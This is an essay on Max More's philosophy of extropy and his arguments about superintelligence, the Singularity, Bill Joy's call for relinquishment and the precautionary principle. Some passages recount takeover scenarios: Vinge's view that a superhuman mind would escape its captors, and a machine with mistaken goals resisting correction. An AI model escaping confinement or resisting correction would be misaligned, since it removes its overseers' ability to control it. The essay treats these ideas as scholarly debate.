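# Max More on superintelligence, AI doom and proposals to pause AI

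## Who Max More is and what extropy means

Max More (born Max T. O'Connor in Bristol, England, in January 1964) is a philosopher and futurist who wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism and co-founded Extropy Institute, the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. Since the 1990s he has argued that people should pursue advanced technology, that machine intelligence is unlikely to cause a sudden break in history, and that bans and pauses do more harm than they prevent. These positions rest on a general philosophy of progress that he began to write down in his twenties, and he uses the word "extropy" for what that philosophy values.

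Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. In 1990, More defined it as any philosophy of life that seeks to use science and technology to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits (reprinted in More and Vita-More 2013, *The Transhumanist Reader*). People who had changed themselves so much that the word "human" no longer described them would be posthuman. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote the influential paper on the idea in 1993, expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end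 of the human era shortly after, as the philosopher Bostrom (2005) recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Some transhumanists thought a Singularity likely, while others, including More, doubted that change would come so abruptly.

### From Max O'Connor to Extropy Institute

O'Connor read philosophy, politics and economics at St Anne's College, Oxford, from 1984 to 1987 and then, according to Metanexus' *More, Max*, won a fellowship in philosophy at the University of Southern California. By then he had joined Alcor, a cryonics organisation that stores dead people's bodies at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can repair both the freezing damage and whatever killed them.

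In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, which had run to seventeen issues by 1996. According to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, he signed his articles O'Connor up to the fifth issue and More from the sixth. The new name stood for his goal, which Bostrom quotes him describing as "always to improve, never to be static". The Observer (1995) found the whole thing rather comic, a lifestyle with its own T-shirts, handshakes and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"). But the magazine also published Robin Hanson on betting markets as a way to settle disputed questions, Ralph Merkle on transferring minds to computers and Nick Szabo on contracts that software enforces. O'Connor's own early pieces included "What's Wrong With Death?" and "Deep Anarchy", so life extension and distrust of the state were both themes from the start.

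Biographers and colleagues disagree about when the magazine became an institute. Metanexus traces the organisation to 1988, the year the magazine began. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* says the institute lasted seventeen years, which implies a start in about 1989. The farewell letter in Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006) and Munk Debates' speaker biography, *Max More*, both give 1990. Bostrom gives 1992, and the older documents support him. In *Extropy Institute* (1997), a statement he wrote as its president, More describes a tax-exempt educational corporation founded in 1992 as an outgrowth of the journal. The magazine announced the launch in its ninth issue, next to version 2.0 of More's principles, and the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted version 2.01 with the date 7 August 1992. The 1990 date probably refers to the looser circle around the magazine, before anyone had incorporated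 it.

In 2006 Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's president and More's wife, wrote to members that the board had voted unanimously to close it because its mission was "essentially completed". History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) reported the news on 9 May. In her letter, she named the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for decisions about new technology, as the work to carry forward. The institute had run an email list and five conferences, which were small but had well-known guests. The third, in 1997, drew 165 people to hear Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology.

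More received his doctorate in 1995 with *The Diachronic Self*, a dissertation on personal identity and what about a person continues through great change over time. The question has practical importance for someone who hopes to live for centuries and alter his own mind. He became president of Alcor in 2010 or 2011 (the biographies differ by a year) and stayed until 2020, when he moved to Biostasis Technologies, another organisation in the same field. More recently, he has written about life expectancy, resource limits and experimental drugs against ageing in his Substack newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, where he began a series on the Singularity in the summer of 2025.

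### The Principles of Extropy

Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988 as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. More defined the term and has revised his definition several times. In *The Extropian Principles*, version 2.6 (More, 1996), extropy is "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) defines it as the extent to which a living or organisational system has intelligence, functional order, vitality, and the capacity and drive to improve. The later definition no longer calls extropy a measure, and neither text gives a unit or a way to weigh one ingredient against another. The 2003 text adds that extropy is a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing, not a real entity or force. Claiming that a technology increases extropy therefore means claiming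 that it benefits people in certain ways, which requires the same evidence as any other claim of benefit.

The principles describe what pursuing extropy involves. More published the first version in 1990. There were five principles in 1996, six in the institute's information sheet of November 1997, and seven from September 1998. That month, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the institute's email list to criticise a draft of the seven, which he wanted to sound "more sober". The 2003 version keeps the seven.

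The first principle, Perpetual Progress, is to seek greater intelligence and effectiveness and a life with no fixed end, and to remove political, cultural and biological limits on further development. More called it Boundless Expansion in 1996, Boundless Improvement in 1997 and Perpetual Progress from 1998, and he changed his description of the hoped-for lifespan from "unlimited" to "indefinite" and then to "open-ended". In the 1996 version he also attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" for its stream of doomsday predictions. He replaced the attack in later versions with a call for rational, non-coercive environmentalism, but the original passage shows that his impatience with predictions of catastrophe predates his quarrel about AI.

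Self-Transformation applies the same idea to the individual. Under this principle, people should improve themselves ethically, intellectually and physically through critical thinking, continual learning and experiment, and eventually through technologies that alter the body and brain. The principle has kept its name, but its text is shorter than in 1996, when it also included long passages on reason and personal responsibility. Those passages now make up much of the two newest principles, Rational Thinking and Self-Direction, so going from five principles to seven added less than two principles' worth of new material.

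Under the principle of Intelligent Technology, More treats technology as a means to better lives, not an end in itself. In every version from 1996 on, he also endorses "careful and cautious development" of powerful technologies and, in the same sentence, refuses to stifle advancement. No version gives a test for telling caution from stifling, a gap More tried to fill with the Proactionary Principle.

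The largest rewording concerns politics. In 1996 the fifth principle was Spontaneous Order, meaning order that arises from many separate decisions without a planner, as market prices do. At the time, More expected societies to evolve away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards autonomous agents whose plans the market would coordinate. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, replaced it with Open Society, meaning free speech, room to experiment, the rule of law and decentralised power, with no attachment to any particular economic structure as an ultimate end. Bostrom reads the change as More distancing himself from an early libertarianism. That seems right, but in every version More holds that no group of experts can understand and control anything as complex as an economy and society, a belief that would make anyone wary of an AI regulator, whatever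 its powers.

Self-Direction, called Self-Ownership in the six-principle list of 1997, leaves individuals free to decide how to change or stay the same and to weigh the risks of experiments on themselves, and it makes them responsible for the results. Here too the wording has softened, from rejecting coercion outright in the 1996 text to rejecting the coercion of "mature, sound minds outside the realm of self-protection" in the 2003 text. The exception matters a good deal for AI because a laboratory that builds a dangerous machine risks other people's lives, unlike someone who takes an untested drug, and a principle about self-experimentation does not settle what those people may do to stop it.

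The last principle, Rational Thinking, is to favour reason over faith and accept no person, institution or book as a final authority. In his chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, More connects this with pancritical rationalism, a theory of knowledge built on the work of the philosopher Karl Popper. According to this theory, beliefs have no certain foundations, and knowledge grows as people make and criticise conjectures. More applies the rule to his own text by numbering its versions and telling readers that they may accept, change or reject each principle separately.

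### What practical optimism claims

Practical Optimism, third on the list, matters most for the later arguments about AI. It was called Dynamic Optimism until 1998. Some readers disliked that name, partly because it reminded them of the bodybuilder Charles Atlas and his "dynamic tension". In a second message headed *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) proposed "practical" as a word that suggested both activity and a critical mind.

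More contrasts the principle with faith. He describes a person of faith as someone who trusts an outside power, whether God, the state or extraterrestrials, to deliver a better future, and therefore waits. The practical optimist sees accelerating science and rising living standards, infers that people can solve further problems by their own efforts, and starts working on them. On this view, good outcomes are achievable if people work for them but are not assured otherwise.

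Small changes in the text show this. In 1996 More wrote that reaching our goals "requires only" that we believe in ourselves, work diligently and stay willing to revise our strategies. From 1998 on, he left out "only", so the text no longer claims that effort is sufficient for success, just that it is necessary, which is more modest and easier to defend. In the same revision, he changed the statement that extropians "project" continuing progress to say that they "project and encourage" it. He also cut the 1996 passage's mention of a Singularity, which it had attributed to "some of us".

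More has defended the modest reading ever since. In January 1999 he objected when Eliezer Yudkowsky equated dynamic optimism with "raving optimism". In a message that Yudkowsky (1999) quotes, More answered that the principle does not imply a future without dangers or problems. Yudkowsky later became the best-known advocate of AI doom, the claim that superintelligent AI would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. In 2013 More wrote that transhumanists affirm the possibility and desirability of progress, "not its inevitability", and that technologies that could improve human nature could also do direct damage, by design or by accident.

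Practical optimism is an attitude as well as a belief, and the two need different support. Positive expectations may well make people try harder, which is a reason to cultivate them, but they are not evidence about how likely a particular technology is to go wrong. The principle also relies heavily on correction. The optimist is supposed to learn from mistakes and try again with a fresh approach, which is possible only if people survive the mistakes. Whether they would get a second attempt after a serious failure with superintelligence is one of the main disagreements between More and the believers in AI doom, and practical optimism does not settle it.

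### Life extension and the price of delay

More's urgency comes from his hope for longer lives. In his view, ageing is a problem that research can solve, and he calls it absurd to meekly accept "natural" limits to the lifespan. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) lists the inevitability of death among the entrenched dogmas that extropians are bold enough to challenge.

If he is right, the date of the solution depends on how fast research moves, and everyone who dies of ageing before then dies of something that later generations will be able to treat. If ageing kills *N* people a year, delaying the research by *d* years leads to roughly *d* × *N* deaths that could have been prevented. The Principles do not include this calculation and only urge people to "maintain the pace of progress" by supporting crucial research. But it follows from what More believes about ageing, and it explains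 why he, unlike someone who thinks death at eighty is natural, cannot regard a pause as a neutral choice.

The calculation holds only if the research succeeds and the restricted technology would have made it succeed sooner. A halt to training large AI systems causes deaths in this sense only to the extent that those systems would have sped up medicine. The same calculation can also favour delay. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in two hundred dies of ageing each year. A year's delay then leads to as many deaths, on average, as a one-in-two-hundred chance of killing everybody now alive. If the delay would cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, it saves lives on More's own way of counting, even without including future generations. So the argument from life extension cannot rule out a pause unless the risk is also judged to be small or a pause is judged to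 do little to reduce it.

Cryonics complicates the sum a little further, because a person whose preservation works can wait for a slow cure. In the 1996 principles, More listed "biostasis" among the "interim measures" against death. But Bostrom reports that cryonics never caught on with the public, and that two of the early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

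## Why More expected a surge rather than a Singularity, 1998 to 2006

More wanted rapid progress but did not expect it to arrive all at once. He explained why in 1998, replying to an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965 and Vinge later turned into a forecast.

### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's forecast

In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Good at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need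 to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century.

He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it. A bigger weakness is that the argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. A machine that designs machines better than people do will find some improvement, but each later one may be harder to find, so progress could slow down rather than explode.

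Vinge gave a reason to expect rapid change. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world. People can imagine what would happen if they did something, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would take us into a future as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye". He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

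AI was only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, people might become closely linked to their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years, for example, might never reach a single human insight. But he thought it would be impossible to confine even a weakly superhuman mind, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would find a way out. He did not think governments could prevent the Singularity either, because any country that banned such machines would only ensure that someone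 else got them first.

### The two assumptions More doubted

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

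More and Vita-More reprint most of the comments, including More's "Singularity Meets Economy". In it he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once AI reached the human level, and that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of superintelligence arriving. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, whereas most doubters questioned that step more than the later ones. Bostrom, another contributor, pointed out that people were using "singularity" for three different things: extremely fast technological change, the creation of superhuman AI, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. More mainly disputed the idea of extremely fast change.

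More granted that weak superhumanity would probably come easily, since engineers could speed up a human-level program. But such a mind would still have a limited imagination, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and have to run experiments and wait for the results. A few such minds would make little difference, and millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no radical break. Strong superhumanity would need fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not found those ideas, so More saw no reason to expect AIs to do better. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

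The comparison with human scientists is the weakest step here. Programmers routinely copy software, change one part of it, run both versions and keep the better one, which a cognitive scientist cannot do with a brain. And because software is easy to copy, a world with one human-level AI would soon have as many as its available computers could run. More's argument that a few fast minds would change little therefore applies to a situation that probably would not last long.

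Hanson gave better support for the same doubt in his comment, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Engineers with computers are in effect much smarter than engineers without them, yet chips had not begun to improve faster, because designing them had become harder too.

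### The economic argument

More found the second assumption even more doubtful. Here he supposed, for the sake of argument, that a leap well beyond human intelligence did come suddenly, and asked what would happen next. His reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence can change the world only by working with other agents, including people, corporations and other machines, and for this it needs plenty of money and their cooperation.
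2. Organisations and institutions change slowly, and physical work takes time however quickly somebody plans it.
3. When one part of a joint process speeds up and the others do not, the slow parts set the pace.
4. The robots and nanotechnology that might let a superintelligence do without these slower partners will not be ready before it arrives.

Therefore, even if superintelligence appears suddenly, its effects on the world will be gradual. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that progress would accelerate beyond anything people were used to, but its curve would not come close to vertical.

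More stated the fourth premise as an exception ("unless" the machinery comes first) and left the third implicit. The arithmetic behind the third is simple, and computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. Let *s* be the share of a project's time spent on things that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as construction, negotiation and clinical trials. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. If *s* is one fifth, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person still needs just over a fifth of the original time. This is the kind of result More had in mind, but it holds only while *s* stays the same, and a superintelligence might look for a way to do the project with less waiting.

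His evidence was that companies had used computers for decades, but their productivity had visibly improved only in the previous few years, as they reorganised their work around the machines. This is good evidence about tools, which raise productivity only once people reorganise the work, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do the reorganising itself, or run a new company with no old habits to unlearn.

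More added that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought they would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines. Superintelligence could then spread quickly, but no single machine would stand out much among billions of augmented humans and corporations full of them. He was not certain of any of this, and ended by promising to tighten his seatbelt and treat all computers with the greatest respect in case he was wrong.

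He also remarked that the idea of an overnight transformation comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. But economics does not rule out very fast growth. A June 1998 abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* describes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's total wealth limits it. Hanson read historical trends as suggesting a switch to the fast mode in roughly 150 years.

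### Replies from Vinge and others

Vinge replied that he still expected the change to be "superfast", although he hoped for a slow transition, which would be much safer. For his reasons, he referred More to his answer to Bostrom, which repeated the comparison with natural selection. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, complained that Vinge was only rephrasing his original paper. If Vinge meant that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century while brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

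Vinge's answers to other contributors challenged More's premises more strongly. Gregory Benford had argued, much as More did in his first premise, that superhumans would depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure. His reply to Anders Sandberg counts against the second premise. He wrote that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in old ones. Bostrom's comment bears on the fourth premise, since he thought a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, in which case it would hardly matter which came first. But all of these replies depend on a superintelligence being able to do the necessary building and testing quickly, which More doubted, and neither side had evidence from a comparable case.

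Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on the email list. The programmer Hal Finney suggested that ideas would come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead while others hung back, so economic growth might be a poor measure of progress. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than people could implement. He was right about the past, but Finney had distinguished progress in the laboratory from progress outside it, and More's economic argument concerns only progress outside the laboratory.

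Vinge himself was not certain that a Singularity would happen. On 15 September he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, but his second choice was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Slower routes through amplified humans and their networks tied for third. He also told More how people might tell which future was coming. If programmers went on engineering large systems deterministically, he would bet on failure. If the most powerful systems of the next ten or fifteen years came to look more like animals than engineered products, a Singularity was likely. Today engineers train the most capable AI systems on data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. By Vinge's test, this is evidence against a permanent software barrier, but it doesn't show how fast the change will be.

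### The dialogue with Kurzweil

In February 2002 More discussed the subject with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who had done most to chart the growth of computing power. In their published exchange, More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, compare three pictures of the Singularity, which More set out:

- **The wall.** Change becomes so fast and deep that people can say nothing useful about what lies beyond a certain point. Some put a date on the wall, often around 2035. Others think that the limit of foresight moves further out as time passes.
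- **The AI-Singularity.** Superintelligent AI follows immediately from human-level AI and leaves people behind, unless it chooses to raise them to its own level. More associated this picture with the roboticist Hans Moravec.
- **The surge.** Progress accelerates and transforms human life rapidly but without a break. People may be at different stages of the change at the same time, and More thought it fairly likely that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence.

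More expected the third, the surge. In 1998 he had contrasted the surge with the Singularity, but now he counted it as a kind of Singularity, because a short historical transition to a posthuman condition would still be an unprecedented break with the past. The change of wording brought him closer to Kurzweil, who also accepted the surge, at least as the conservative view.

Kurzweil backed it with a small mathematical model. In the model, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W* and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. Without the constants, d*W*/d*t* = *W*, so both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth keeps rising, but neither quantity ever becomes infinite.

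Moravec had told him that this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. If *V* grows as *e* to the power *W*, both quantities become infinite at a finite date. The same happens if *V* grows only as the square of *W*. Then d*W*/d*t* = *W*², and the solution *W* = 1/(*T* − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*. Kurzweil and Moravec settled on an assumption between their original two, and Kurzweil concluded that a rather subtle difference in assumptions determines whether the model produces a surge or a Singularity. This sensitivity is a reason not to rely much on either curve to predict which will happen.

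More called Kurzweil's trend analysis the most persuasive anyone had produced, but he doubted that it applied to the use of technology as well as to its invention. He had worked with businesses that bought customer-relations software but failed to benefit because they had not changed their processes or their employees' incentives. Engineers had invented fuel cells decades earlier, but these were only then becoming a serious source of energy. Programming tools also seemed to improve slowly. More argued that different parts of technology and society would advance at different speeds, "with the slower holding back the faster". Kurzweil replied that adoption times were themselves getting shorter. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, which was slower than the yearly doubling he gave for hardware but still exponential.

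More's and Kurzweil's dates were surprisingly close. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell its conversation from a person's, and he expected the Singularity around 2045. More expected his surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He admitted that he could not model his braking factors and that they might delay the surge by only two years, or perhaps twenty. This wide range makes the surge hard to refute. A transformation in the 2030s would fit it about as well as one in the 2080s, and only a transformation that took just weeks or months would clearly count against it.

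They disagreed more sharply about whether anything could stop the process. Kurzweil considered it essentially impossible to halt. He said two world wars had not disrupted the underlying trends and the Great Depression had caused only a slight deviation. More agreed that a general reversal was unlikely, but he thought a terrorist attack with a deadly infection could cause one. He also objected that an average can hide local failures, such as a patient dying because religious conservatives have delayed stem cell research.

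More objected partly on moral grounds to treating the Singularity as inevitable. Millions of Western Christians look forward to a "rapture" that will suddenly carry the saved to a better place, and he feared that otherwise rational people would come to see the Singularity in the same way, as a fixed date on which somebody else's work would save them. He called such people "Passive Singularitarians". He said he already saw a distressing number of people who hoped to live for centuries but apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil also disliked passivity but wondered whether the longing for salvation might exist "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", in which case religions had hijacked it. More replied that nobody had designed human beings to anticipate anything. His warning follows from his practical optimism, but it concerns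 how people hold the belief, and a forecast can attract passive believers and still be correct.

### An AI that improves itself in the laboratory

Customers, regulators and reluctant managers slow the use of a technology. They have much less influence over a laboratory that uses its AI to develop the AI's next version, because the laboratory is its own customer. In a 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary firm of this sort, which Hanson called UberTool. It keeps using its tools to improve its tools until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance.

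The answer depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the last. Suppose an AI doubles its ability in a year and every later doubling takes half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they all fit within two years. If each doubling instead takes 50% longer than the one before, only four fit in the first ten years. Hanson's argument that easy improvements run out helps decide which case is closer to the truth, while More's argument about slow institutions does not, so on this question Hanson's is the better argument for a surge.

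More's point that a fast thinker must still wait for experiments does apply inside the laboratory. If every doubling needs a month of trials that thought cannot shorten, the curve cannot become vertical. But it can still double twelve times in a year, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. More would be right that this is not a mathematical singularity, but it would hardly seem gradual to people outside the laboratory.

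A laboratory also needs computers and electricity, which it has to buy from the wider economy. Sandberg raised a similar problem in the 1998 symposium. He thought a small group would find it very hard to get far ahead of everybody else in all areas, because advanced projects need specialists from so many fields. He put the smallest group that could go on developing technology indefinitely somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. AIs that could do the specialists' work would reduce the number of people required, but the group would still need chip factories and power stations. A runaway laboratory is therefore probably limited by how far better software can take it on the machines it already has. If that is not very far, More's economic brakes will slow it again once it has to buy new machines.

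If it is far enough for the laboratory to produce a superintelligence, though, the economic argument applies with full force to most of the good that More hoped for, but much less to harm. A cure for ageing needs trials, factories and doctors, and thinking faster would not remove the wait for patients to grow old. Vinge's prisoner needs only one jailer to make a mistake, not a whole industry to reorganise. An attack on computer networks needs no customers or approval. So someone who accepted all four of More's premises would have better reason to expect the benefits to be slow than the dangers, and could still worry about a sudden catastrophe.

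### Superwisdom

The harm a superintelligence would do depends partly on its judgement and aims. More discussed the relation between intelligence and wisdom at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives his title as "Cognitive and Emotional Singularities: Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the conference's founders as Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and MIRI itself, a research organisation then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

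In the press release, the organisers assigned each main speaker a question. Yudkowsky (2006) sent the release to the Extropy email list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The organisers asked Kurzweil whether the takeoff would be gradual or rapid and how people would stay in control. They asked More whether "our emotional, social, psychological, ethical intelligence and self-awareness" would keep up with our expanding cognitive abilities. The organisers posted audio of all the talks, according to *Is the singularity near?* (2006), but neither the press release nor the list of talks contains More's answer.

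The question fits what More had expected since 1998, because it is about "our" abilities, and so about people who enlarge their own minds. They would begin with human feelings and values, and the danger would be that their wisdom fell behind their cleverness. A machine built from scratch need not begin with human values at all. Bostrom had argued in the 1998 symposium that such a machine would not adopt worthier goals merely because it was intelligent. If its makers made a serious enough mistake, its only goal might be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. On that view, the makers have to get the machine's values right before it is powerful enough to resist correction.

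## From Bill Joy's call for relinquishment to the Proactionary Principle, 2000 to 2006

If nobody knows how to give a powerful machine the right values, one option is not to build it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and a developer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, recommended this in *Wired* in April 2000. More disagreed, and over the next five years he turned his objections into the Proactionary Principle, which calls for presuming freedom to innovate and for weighing the downsides of restricting a technology as well as those of the technology itself. He has relied on it ever since, including when arguing against the 2023 call for a pause.

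### Joy's case for relinquishment

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil at a conference. He came to fear genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. The Register (2000) picked out destructive self-replication as his main concern. An engineered virus or a machine that builds copies of itself can keep spreading, whereas a nuclear bomb explodes only once. Joy also thought that misusing these technologies would require knowledge rather than large factories or rare raw materials, so small groups and even individuals could cause mass destruction.

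Joy proposed relinquishment, in which people would hold back from the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". In a passage that More (2006) quotes, Joy wrote that enforcement would require a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale, and that this would create tension with privacy and trade secrets. The comparison is discouraging because the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001.

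### More's reply to Joy

More answered Joy within weeks. Extropy Institute published *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) on its website on 7 May, and More announced it to the press eleven days later in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). He argued that relinquishment could not work and that even trying it would be wrong.

His practical objection was that six billion people, many badly in need of what these technologies offered, would not give them up, and that the technologies also had military uses. The world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Forcing everyone to comply, he argued, would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia". If careful developers stopped while careless or malicious ones continued, the dangerous knowledge would end up with the people most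 likely to misuse it. More therefore wanted open societies to move faster, because only those with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves against attacks and accidents elsewhere. He wanted them to work on defences against nanotechnology, on faster ways to decode and disable engineered germs, and on "means of limiting runaway independent superintelligent AI".

More accepted some restraint. Kurzweil had suggested a "fine-grained" relinquishment of particular dangerous designs, and More mentioned Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that stop working unless supplied with an ingredient that is rare in nature. More thought such rules were worth having even though reckless developers would ignore them. Kurzweil (2000) argued much the same that October in *Promise and Peril*, calling the technologies inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and oversight.

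The nuclear example supports More's case less than he thought. Fewer than ten countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, 55 years after the first ones, partly because treaties and inspections had made them hard to get. Even imperfect restraint can delay the spread of a weapon for decades. More's better argument comes from Joy himself. If knowledge alone is enough to make a weapon, inspectors have no equivalent of a uranium plant to look for, and even a partial ban would be much harder to enforce. But this also weakens More's plan to stay ahead. A lead in technology may deter a government, but it is unlikely to deter one angry person with a laboratory, so the defence has to exist before the attack. More's own economic argument of 1998 implies that such a defence will be slow to arrive.

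AI raises another difficulty, because a careful laboratory that hurries to build superintelligence before its rivals may still lose control of its own machine. An engineered germ, by contrast, is dangerous mainly because somebody else may release it, and having studied germs first helps. More's answer was the integration of people and machines, which he had expected since 1998. He now urged people to speed it up, borrowing the phrase "embrace and extend" from business strategy, so that there would never be a separate race of machines to fear. This depends on human enhancement keeping pace with free-standing AI. So far it has not, since the most capable AI systems run in data centres and don't extend anybody's brain.

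In his ethical objection, More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction. He compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, and said that Joy, like Pascal, had loaded the dice. More put the chance of a successful global relinquishment at practically zero and thought the sacrifice would be very great, because billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the forbidden technologies might cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction of humanity" that goes unnoticed because people die one at a time.

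He went further, writing that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value the free search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits. Like Nietzsche, he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". This fits his earlier concession only if losing the knowledge counts as a great loss in itself. A person may reasonably prefer a short life of discovery to a long one without it, but that is a poor reason to risk the lives of billions who have not made that choice. More did not repeat the claim in the Proactionary Principle, where he defended innovation as vital to humanity's survival and well-being.

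### The precautionary principle and More's objections to it

By 2005 More was calling Joy's proposal "precautionary relinquishment" and treating it as one version of the precautionary principle, which already guided much environmental policy. Under that principle, people should restrict an activity they suspect of serious harm until somebody shows it to be safe. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More traces the principle to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and finds three elements in every version: a possible harm to people or the environment, scientific uncertainty about cause and effect, and a justification for taking precautions anyway.

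Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even before scientists have established the cause, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, the threatened damage must be serious or irreversible. Governments then may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they do not have to ban anything. More also quotes a version, without naming its source, that would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless.

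He has six complaints about the principle. Its users assume the worst case, neglect established dangers (especially natural ones), treat restrictions as harmless, ignore the benefits of technology, put the burden of proof on innovators, and abandon the common law, which bases liability for injuries on how foreseeable the risk was. He says restrictions can do harm because richer countries are healthier, so a rule that slows the economy can itself cause deaths.

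The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agrees with him on that point. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) quotes Sunstein's view that the principle is "deeply incoherent" because precautions create risks too. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs, but they also keep good drugs from people who need them, so a rule against taking risks both requires the trials and forbids them. This is a serious problem for the Wingspread wording, but much less of one for Rio's, because a government can count lost benefits when it decides whether a measure is cost-effective. More is therefore wrong to call all versions inadequate on these grounds. Some defenders of precaution do not start from bans. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), describes an "active" form, in which people who identify a risk look for a less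 risky way to get the same result.

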